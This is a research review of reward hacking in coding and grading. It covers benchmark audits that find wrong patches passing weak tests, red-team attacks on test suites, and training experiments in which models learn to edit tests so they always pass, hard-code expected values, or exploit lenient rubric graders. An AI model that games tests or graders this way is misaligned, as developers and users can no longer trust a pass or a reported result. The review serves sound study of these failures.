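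With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the rate rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Some of these patches may be legitimate, differing from the reference only where the bug report leaves the behaviour open. Rajan therefore did a second count that included only patches that differ on a case the bug report describes. The rates fell sharply, to 8.2% for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one, but the ratio between them hardly changed.

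The 57.8% also depends on the attacker seeing 30 lines of the reference solution, which a model in training wouldn't have. Without them, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of the tasks. That is still above 22.4%, but only by about five tasks out of 49, and all 49 come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects. I put more weight on the direction of the change than on its size.

These figures are shares of tasks, whereas a false-positive rate is a share of wrong answers. But like the program-repair results, they support the earlier point that a suite's false-positive rate depends partly on the generator. The rate can therefore rise when a new generator arrives, even if nobody changes the tests or uses them for training. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) makes the similar point that more capable agents may later discover gaps that did not matter when a benchmark was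 created.

A stronger generator doesn't necessarily make a pass less reliable, though. Sonnet 5.5 wrote bad patches because it was told to. If it were trying to fix the bug, it might write fewer wrong patches of every kind, including those that pass. The attack measures which wrong patches the tests would accept, and this matters most if something, such as a reward, later pushes the model towards writing them.

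Careful test writing seems to help, but not always enough. SWE-bench Pro V2's developers spent 404 hours repairing the benchmark before release, but Rajan's attacker got a wrong patch through on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks, the attacker succeeded on only 2 of 62.

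Attacks can also miss faults unrelated to shortcuts. For each of 40 scientific tasks, Rajan took the reference solution's output, damaged it in known ways (for example, by adding noise or shuffling rows) and submitted it to the grader. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, and none of the simple attacks had exposed these five. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value, so it accepted a table whose main results were all missing.

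### Wrong passes in ordinary work

To find out how often models write such patches without being asked to, an auditor has to examine work that passed in normal use. Rajan did this for the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model trained on another model's successful attempts at synthetic bug-fixing tasks. Of 873 patches that had passed their tests, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case the bug report describes. After further review, Rajan classed 60 of the 873 (6.9%) as wrong fixes. A second pass through the rest of the dataset's 5,016 attempts raised the count to 324.

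The gap between 19.4% and 6.9% shows how much depends on deciding which differences matter. Claude models judged which patches were wrong, without any human labels. The count is a lower bound because the auditor tried only a few inputs per patch.

Open-SWE-Traces, a collection of coding attempts released by Nvidia, had fewer errors. Of 384 passing patches in a sample, Rajan judged 9 (2.3%) wrong. In two of the nine tasks, the tests checked only unrelated work that the original developers had bundled into the same change, so a patch that ignored the reported bug could get full reward.

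*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, one AI agent listed what the instructions required and wrote tests for requirements the patch may have missed, keeping only tests that the reference solution passed. A second agent then discarded any test that checked something the instructions didn't require. A patch that failed any remaining test counted as wrong.

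| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

The two highest rates are on benchmarks whose developers wrote new tests to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. This may be partly because longer tasks have more requirements to miss. The SWE-Marathon figure also covers only two tasks.

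Some of these failures are clear. In one DeepSWE task, a compressed snapshot had to be smaller than another file, but the tests compared only the sizes. One model's code passed by cutting bytes off the end of the compressed data until it was small enough, which left a file that nobody could decompress. Other failures are more debatable. A patch for a small programming language handled reversed lists correctly except when a program assigned a list to a reversed copy of its own positions. The instructions imply that this should work, but many users would never try it.

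Rajan's audit of DeepSWE confirmed far fewer wrong patches, only 12 of 1,344 passes (0.9%). The two audits used different models and attempts, and Rajan excluded some tasks with known faults, but the main reason for the gap may be the standard for calling a patch wrong. Rajan found that 542 of the 1,344 patches (40.3%) differed from the reference on something the instructions state, close to the 43.5% from Yao and colleagues. Two AI reviewers both called 47 of these patches wrong. A stricter review of those 47 confirmed 12 as wrong, called 20 harmless and left 15 undecided.

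A pass on DeepSWE is very reliable if the work only has to follow the instructions roughly, but not much better than a coin toss if it has to follow them completely. Someone who wants a rough prototype might accept the 0.9% figure, but a company that plans to run the code without reading it should probably worry about the 43.5%.

### Do weak tests raise benchmark scores?

If models regularly benefit from weak tests, they should score higher on hackable tasks than on others of the same difficulty. Rajan checked this with published results from 134 model submissions to SWE-bench Verified, using difficulty ratings from human developers. Sonnet 5.5 had hacked 28 of the tasks in one run. The submitted models passed those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than comparable tasks, and 130 of the 134 submissions showed a gap in this direction.

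A confounder weakens this apparently strong evidence that weak tests inflate scores. Some tasks are almost impossible to pass, perhaps because their tests demand a detail that nobody could guess, so an attacker can't hack them and an honest model can't solve them. Sonnet 5.5 passed the tests with at least one patch, correct or not, on 32 tasks, including all 28 hackable ones. Comparing those 32 tasks with the rest gives a gap of 27.1 points, nearly as large as the original.

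After Rajan controlled for whether the attacker could pass a task at all, randomly chosen tasks produced a gap as large about 9% of the time. For tasks that the attacker hacked in at least two of three runs, the figure fell to 1.4%. Rajan calls the remaining evidence "real but modest", which seems right. Only four of the 39 tasks that the attacker passed in any run were never hacked, so there are very few passable tasks with sound tests for comparison.

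### Tests that reject correct work

Tasks that are nearly impossible to pass are common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. The other faulty tasks had different problems.

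In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The bug report doesn't contain this name, so a model that fixes the bug with a function called anything else fails at the import, before the tests check its fix.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. Auditing these tasks is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but not tests that accept wrong work, because models usually pass tasks with overly lenient tests. This is probably why OpenAI and Rajan found such different faults in the same benchmark.

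OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. Its AI-assisted review found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers found 34.1% broken. Tests that checked too little were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the AI-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit, reported that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

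The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count, about 170 tasks had faults other than weak tests, such as overly strict tests or misleading instructions, leaving 561 without such faults. A model with this score must have passed at least 26 of those 170 tasks, on which an honest solution should have failed or needed some luck to pass.

A model can pass tests by using memorized information that the task doesn't provide. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the software in question, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and this information allowed it to pass.

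Such a test, used as a reward, would favour this kind of recall over ordinary problem-solving. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the "get_annotation" task. Three fix the bug properly but fail because they use a different function name, four are wrong and fail, and one uses the remembered name and passes. The advantage formula gives the passing attempt +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so training discourages the three good fixes as much as the four bad ones. If the passing attempt had instead tampered with the tests, it would have received the same +2.65.

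Rejecting correct work also makes a pass weaker evidence, even if the tests accept no more wrong work. If an unstated requirement cut the correct passes in the original example of 1,000 answers from 392 to 80, and the same 60 wrong ones still passed, precision would fall from 86.7% to 57.1% and the likelihood ratio from 9.8 to 2. A developer who tightens a suite to keep out wrong work can make a pass less informative if the new tests also reject enough correct work.

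### From a gap in the tests to a trained habit

An attacker's success rate could overstate what happens in training, because the attacker is told to look for a gap, while a model trying to solve the task might never write a table of 16 expected queries. It could also understate what happens, because the attacker makes only a few attempts per task, while a training run may make thousands and reinforce whatever passes.

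The audits include one small comparison involving a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning on R2E-Gym, another collection of tasks from open-source projects. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 43% of the 14 tasks that the earlier version of Rajan's audit had flagged as hackable and 29% of the other 35. With so few tasks, the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.53), and three of the 14 flags were mistaken. Rajan makes no claim about the effect of training.

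A faulty checker also let wrong fixes into SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data. How much they affected the model is unclear, because it saw many more good examples and may have learned mostly from those. Measuring the effect would require training one copy of the model with weaker tests and another with stronger tests, then comparing their work using tests that neither copy trained on.

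## Training experiments with test suites as the reward

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained copies of one small model on the same 250 tasks and changed only the tests that supplied the reward. Zhang preregistered the main measurements and the threshold for a harmful effect before collecting the data.

The tasks come from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A separate project, EvalPlus, has generated about 105 more tests for each exercise. The model was rewarded for passing the original tests in five runs and only the new tests in five others. All ten runs started from the same model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct) and lasted 400 training steps, and both groups used the same random seeds. Zhang then tested every trained model on 292 tasks it hadn't trained on, scoring the answers with the larger test suites.

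On these new tasks, the models trained on 105 tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher. The 95% upper bound on the difference is 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had chosen in advance as the largest acceptable loss. So the weak tests did little measurable harm, but training improved scores on new tasks by only about two points, and a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain.

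The rewards differed much more, by 8.37 points. On the training tasks, the weakly tested models passed 58.8% of the time and the strongly tested ones 50.4%. Comparing the models by reward would have suggested that the weakly tested ones were much better programmers, but they were no better on new tasks.

### What the weak tests rewarded

In the five runs with weak tests, 2,821 answers passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. They made up 8.8% of all answers and about 15% of those that earned a reward. A failed test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, so Zhang classified all 2,821 answers using written rules. Some of the generated tests rejected correct code, and others used inputs that the task doesn't allow.

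That left 1,342 programs, or 47.57%, with real bugs. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster in a few tasks. The first set of rules had given 68.84%, and each revision could only lower the figure, so the final figure is probably not too high. If the answers that passed both suites were correct, about 93% of the programs that passed during training were correct.

Zhang could predict where these errors would occur. Before training, the model wrote 16 answers to each task, and Zhang calculated what share of the passing answers failed the larger suite. On the 77 tasks where this share was above zero, 45.9% of the answers rewarded during training were false positives, meaning they failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks. Fixing the tests for 18 tasks would have removed about half of all false positives.

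Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Real bugs made up 45.37% of the false positives for the deepseek model and 62.78% for the Llama model, although Zhang reviewed the Llama answers less thoroughly.

### Selection or learned exploitation

Under pure selection, the share of passing answers that are wrong should stay constant on each task. In Zhang's main experiment, the overall share barely changed. Of the rewarded answers, 14.5% failed the larger suite in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share was already 15.3% for the untrained model.

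The untrained models made the same mistakes. Zhang picked 11 tasks with recurring errors, sampled new answers from all three untrained models, and kept those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. On 9 of the 11 tasks (7 if the answers are pooled instead of averaged by model), the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these answers as after training. On the task with the largest recurring error, the 55 programs with confirmed bugs were all different, so the model hadn't converged on a single exploit. A search found no signs of deliberate gaming.

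In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing answer was wrong, so all of the group's positive advantage went to wrong answers. But such groups didn't become more common during training.

A pass lost a little of its value as evidence even though the 15% held steady. The models' accuracy on the training tasks rose slightly while precision stayed the same, which is only possible if the likelihood ratio fell slightly. Selection alone would cause this kind of loss.

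The flat rate is weaker evidence against learned exploitation than it may seem from the 400 training steps. Zhang's totals imply about 6,400 answers per run, or roughly 26 per task, which is about three groups of eight. With so few attempts per task, a model slowly learning an exploit could show the same flat rate as pure selection would.

Zhang therefore ran the two other models for 800 steps, with three runs for each model and each set of tests, and again found no growth in the share of groups where every pass was a false positive. For the DeepSeek model, the analysis could detect a rise of about 3.4 points over the whole run. For the Llama model, it had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points. All of these models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks are short. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks.

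### Why random errors average out

Most earlier experiments on unreliable rewards used random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on MBPP. Each time the model returned to a problem, they decided at random whether to swap passes and failures for the whole group of answers.

Late in training, scores were within 1 point of those from normal training at every error rate tested up to 20%, about 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. These estimates are rough because there were only 90 validation problems. At the 20% rate, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

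The advantage formula explains why the model could still learn. In a group with two passes out of eight, each passing answer has an advantage of +1.73. Reversing the results turns this into −1.73. If that happens 20% of the time, the average is:

0.8 × 1.73 − 0.2 × 1.73 = 1.04

An error rate of p multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2p. As long as p is below 50%, the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. Errors in the results for individual answers seem to do more harm, because they change which answers in a group look best. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for 10% of individual answers, the best validation score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, though they ran this test only twice.

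A persistent error has nothing to cancel it. The sorting program, for example, passes its three tests every time the model writes it.

This also shows why the threshold theory of Rad and colleagues doesn't quite fit real test suites. They found that wrong answers die out if J, the pass rate of correct answers minus that of wrong ones, is positive and the error rates stay fixed. If the larger suite is taken as the truth, about 99% of correct answers and 18% of wrong ones passed Zhang's weak tests, so J was about 0.8. Under the theory, the false positives should have been dying out, but their share fell in only one of the three models. J can be high even when some wrong answers always pass, because it is an average over all wrong answers.

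In their idealised model, Rad and colleagues prove that when several kinds of correct answer earn the same reward, the kind that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. By the same mathematics, a wrong program that always passes, such as the sorting program, would crowd out the correct programs if it started out as the most common passing answer.

Persistent errors aren't always catastrophic, though. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment in which the errors in the answer key came from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong in this way, and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

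### Errors that one behaviour can trigger

Persistent errors do far more damage when a single behaviour triggers them on many tasks. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, demonstrated this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could check every answer exactly. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and deliberately added errors to the checker. In some runs, it accepted any answer that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies:

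| What the checker accepted | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Only correct answers | 85.6% |
| Correct answers, and any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Correct answers, and any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and mostly continued to reason correctly. Once nearly every answer passed, the advantages were close to zero, so learning stopped. With "python", training reinforced a way of answering along with the word. The model began to write Python-like code and made up the output because it couldn't run the code.

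Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage to predict which triggers do the most harm. It is the average advantage of the answers that contain the trigger, calculated as if the checker made no errors. In a group with two correct answers out of eight, a trigger that appears in one correct answer and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58) ÷ 2, or about +0.58. If it appears only in wrong answers, the value is −0.58.

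Common triggers led to collapse if their value was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear, because most of the reward still went to correct answers that didn't contain them, but rare triggers with a positive value could spread along with the correct answers.

The initial false-positive rate predicted the result poorly. In another version, the checker accepted roughly correct answers, and by about step 50 it accepted nearly every wrong answer the model gave. Accuracy stopped improving but didn't collapse. Egashira and colleagues then had the checker accept rough answers only if they were too high, or only if too low. This halved the range of accepted errors, yet the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

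A model can more easily overcome persistent false negatives if it can find another way to express a correct answer. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for wrong passes to gain on correct ones:

(w − c) · (c − f) + q × |w − c|² > 0

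Here w, c and f are the average directions of parameter change that make wrong passes, correct answers and failing answers more likely, and q is the share of passes that are wrong. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over failing ones also favour wrong passes over correct ones. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so wrong passes can reinforce their own growth. The derivation assumes that the checker accepts every correct answer and that training follows the exact gradient.

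If wrong passes come from the same kind of attempt as correct answers, w and c should be nearly equal and both terms close to zero. This may be why the false positives in Zhang's experiment didn't spread. A separate shortcut that works across tasks makes w and c very different.

Moya and colleagues also trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits, so copying the hint always passed. They first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints, along with some failing answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, 99.4% of its answers passed but only 2.2% were correct. If training had only filtered out failing answers, about half of the passing answers would have been correct.

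### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks based on a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers and target, where it must fill in an expression, and another with the code that tests the expression. It can edit both files, so it can cheat as it could in real programming work.

The reward depends on whether the test file reports success. The researchers also check the expression against the original numbers and target, but never use this result in training. They count an attempt as reward hacking if the test file reports success but the expression fails their separate check, so they can measure the false positives exactly.

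Eight models were trained with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the game, even though they could have edited the tests at any time.

Next, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned those six models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. This kind of fine-tuning is a common way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the tests, but 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer.

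After this fine-tuning, the models still hardly ever hacked. But during reinforcement learning, two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, started hacking within 100 steps and went on to hack in 80% to 90% of attempts. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time, so at most 3.7% of its passes could be correct. The other four models hacked much less, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never did.

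The hacks in the fine-tuning data caused most of this. When the researchers removed them and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems. In another experiment, they gave three smaller models 2,000 examples each and varied the share of hacks. Models given 5% hacks began hacking later than those given 10% or 20%.

The data also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced the test with one that always reported success. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without seeing examples, changed the target to a number it could reach.

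The behavior carried over to other programming tasks, where the models could see up to three of each problem's tests and the rest were hidden. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, Khalifa and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to flag solutions that copied expected values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed those tests, GPT-5-nano flagged 4% before this training and 41% afterwards. It agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers, so these figures are approximate, but a few disputed cases could not explain such a large increase.

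### Listing answers instead of finding a rule

A model can find a shortcut that works on many tasks without access to the tests. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles about trains in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple checker tests whether the model's answer gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle. The model can pass by listing the eastbound trains instead of finding a rule.

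A stricter checker renames the trains and their cars, then tests the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that includes "train0" fails because no train has that name anymore. The difference between the two checkers' results shows how often the model relied on the names.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the simple checker and the other by the stricter one, and scored both with both checkers throughout. In the run rewarded by the simple checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250, so a developer who stopped at step 200 would have had little reason to suspect a problem. After that, the simple checker's score kept rising while the stricter checker's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the run rewarded by the stricter checker, the gap stayed near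 zero.

The researchers also gave 1,000 puzzles to existing models. Olmo-3 32B never used the shortcut, but Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of reinforcement learning for longer, used it 13 times. GPT-5-nano used it 368 times. No model without this kind of training used the shortcut, but neither did two of the Olmo models that had it. The researchers also had to guess how OpenAI's models were trained. For both reasons, the comparison between models is weaker evidence than the training experiment.

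### Why exploitation grew in some experiments

| Experiment | How wrong answers passed | What happened during training |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Bugs that three tests missed, different on each task | Share of passes stayed at about 15% over 400 steps |
| Egashira and colleagues | A rough answer | Nearly all wrong answers passed by about step 50 |
| Moya and colleagues | Copying a hint | 2.2% of answers were correct after 20 rounds |
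| Khalifa and colleagues | Editing the test or the problem | Started within 100 steps, reached 80–90% of attempts in two models |
| Helff and colleagues | Listing the trains | Scores diverged from about step 250 |

In every experiment where exploitation grew, the same behaviour worked on many tasks, so learning to cheat on one task helped the model cheat on others. In Zhang's experiment, by contrast, a program that mishandled one unusual input did not help the model cheat on a different exercise.

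The shortcuts also passed more often than honest attempts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard task. In one, it edits the test and passes. In the other seven, it tries to solve the problem and passes once. The two passing attempts each get an advantage of +1.73, but the seven honest attempts average −0.25 because six of them failed. Training therefore makes the model more likely to edit the test and less likely to try to solve the problem. If all seven honest attempts had passed, every advantage would have been zero.

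Shortcuts are more common on hard tasks. Across all the models Helff and colleagues tested, 458 shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles and 40 from the easier half. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar pattern in models that could overwrite their grading program. The models' early attempts to do so failed, and they went back to solving the tasks. They later tried again and succeeded, most readily when solving the tasks earned them little reward. One model ended up hacking 99.9% of the time.

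A model also has to find the shortcut. Six of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* never found it on their own, but a small number of examples was enough for two of those six to do so. A model doesn't have to discover anything to copy a hint or give a rough answer, which may be why these exploits spread so quickly.

The amount of training also differed, and the number of steps is a poor measure of it. Egashira and colleagues sampled 256 answers at each step, so by step 50 their models had produced 12,800 answers, twice as many as Zhang's models produced in 400 steps.

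## Training experiments with model graders as the reward

In several of those experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut before training because they had built it in. A model grader's errors are harder to list in advance. To find them, someone has to judge the same answers a second time, which is expensive if people do it.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced human judges with a "gold" grader, a model with 6 billion parameters whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, using up to 90,000 of its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a generator with 1.2 billion parameters against one of the smaller graders, and used the gold grader only to track true quality.

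Both scores rose at first. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the imitation's score kept rising, which the researchers call overoptimisation.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues describe quality as a function of the generator's distance from the starting model. They measure this distance by the KL divergence:

KL divergence = average of log(new probability ÷ starting probability)

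The logarithm is the natural one, and the average covers the answers that the trained model gives. If the starting model chose evenly among eight answers and the trained model always gives one of them, the divergence is log 8, or about 2.08. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the true score:

best-of-N: true score = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(a − b log d)

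A score of zero means the same quality as the starting model. The number a reflects how much quality improves at first, and b reflects how strongly overoptimisation pulls it back down. Both depend on the grader. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

| d | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 (the peak) | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
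| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

For any positive a and b, this curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. In the experiments without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. So if quality peaked at step 1,000, the generator would be about as good at step 2,700 as before training and worse after that, but the imitation's score would not show the decline.

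In best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on N and equals log N − (N − 1)/N. Even with 60,000 samples, it is only about 10, so d is about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended it to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement, so the same d doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

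Larger graders moved the peak to a larger d. In reinforcement learning, as the grader grew, a stayed about the same and b shrank. In the example above, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from d = 2.7 to 4.5 and raise it from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data for the grader also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, graders of every size were barely better than chance.

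A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but their true scores peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

The gold grader is itself a model, so these curves leave out any difference between its scores and what people want. The actual loss could therefore be larger.

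Some later methods skip the separate grader and train the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, on a summarisation task. When they allowed the model to move far from its starting point, it often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

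### How far preference data goes

The 2022 experiments showed that more comparisons help, but gave no simple rule for how much. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived for true quality provides one. Apart from constants, the largest possible gain in true quality grows with

√ min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader. Moving further from the starting model helps only until K reaches about log M. After that, the developer needs more data, and a lot of it. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data would raise the maximum gain by only about 40%.

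The tests of this rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold grader and imitations of it with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest imitation, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The data are therefore clear evidence that the gains grow very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The tests used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, so nobody has yet checked the rule by training a generator.

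### Accurate graders that make poor rewards

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that the grader that agrees best with people on a fixed set of examples can be the wrong choice, though a developer would probably pick it. They trained graders to pick the better of two short stories, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold grader. Some graders wrote out their reasoning before choosing, while others only gave a verdict.

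The reasoning graders were more accurate than the verdict-only graders on stories written by people, but they usually worked less well as rewards. In seven of eight matched comparisons, generators trained with the verdict-only graders reached higher peak ratings. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, the generator's gold rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. The peak was 961 with a verdict-only grader of the same size.

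The result shows that a grader's accuracy on a fixed set, measured before training, is an unreliable guide to how it will perform as a reward. It doesn't show that reasoning makes a grader easier to exploit, because the researchers also trained the two kinds of grader differently. The gold grader, like the graders that did best, gives only a verdict, so it may favor the same answers they do. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

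### Graders that credit unmet rubric criteria

When a rubric supplies the reward, each question has its own weighted criteria, and the grader decides which of them the answer meets:

reward = weight of the criteria marked as met ÷ total weight

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. In each run, a single grader supplied the reward, either GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive one. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers by the same rubrics but never influenced training.

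Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training grader that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false. A criterion counted as false progress only if the whole panel rejected it, so the actual shares may be higher. The pattern was the same for generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

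On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

The most common error was giving full credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion. For example, if a criterion required an answer to warn that a drug can irritate the stomach and to advise taking it with food, the grader might give full credit for the warning alone. In other cases, it credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a passage that was only roughly on topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The generator seems to have found more chances to exploit the same types of error without finding new types.

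In every run, the training grader's score was highest at or near the end, so a developer could not have used it to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal in the generator's probabilities. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. In all four main runs, this drop reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

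### Rubrics that leave out what matters

A better grader can't fix a rubric that omits something important. To test for this, the panel of three judges compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong grader. When the judges were given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the model's earlier answers on 78.4%.

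The judges also rated each answer without the rubric, on seven-point scales. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics' weighting seems a likely reason for this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. It's much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead, and a generator can earn credit for mentioning things by writing more. The trained model's answers became much longer and contained more false claims.

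The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and nobody has tested it by retraining the model with reweighted rubrics. The researchers also trained only one model per setup. The panel may have its own biases, perhaps against long answers, but a general bias against length wouldn't explain the extra false claims.

This failure would occur even with a perfect grader. The first failure resembles a test harness that misreports a test's result, and the second resembles a test suite that has no test for duplicates.

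### Judges without a reference answer

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied a grader that had neither a rubric nor a reference solution. The experiment used grade-school mathematics problems, with a hidden answer key to show which answers were correct. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each question and judged whether each was right. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

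After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. In one run with detailed results, correct answers were about 1.5 times as likely to pass as wrong ones before training, and 1.07 times as likely afterwards. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's results barely changed, so the rise in acceptance came from training on the judge.

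The accepted errors were mostly tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic. Judge models not used in training also accepted them. The false-positive rate rose from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model and from 57% to 77% for a Qwen model more than three times the generator's size.

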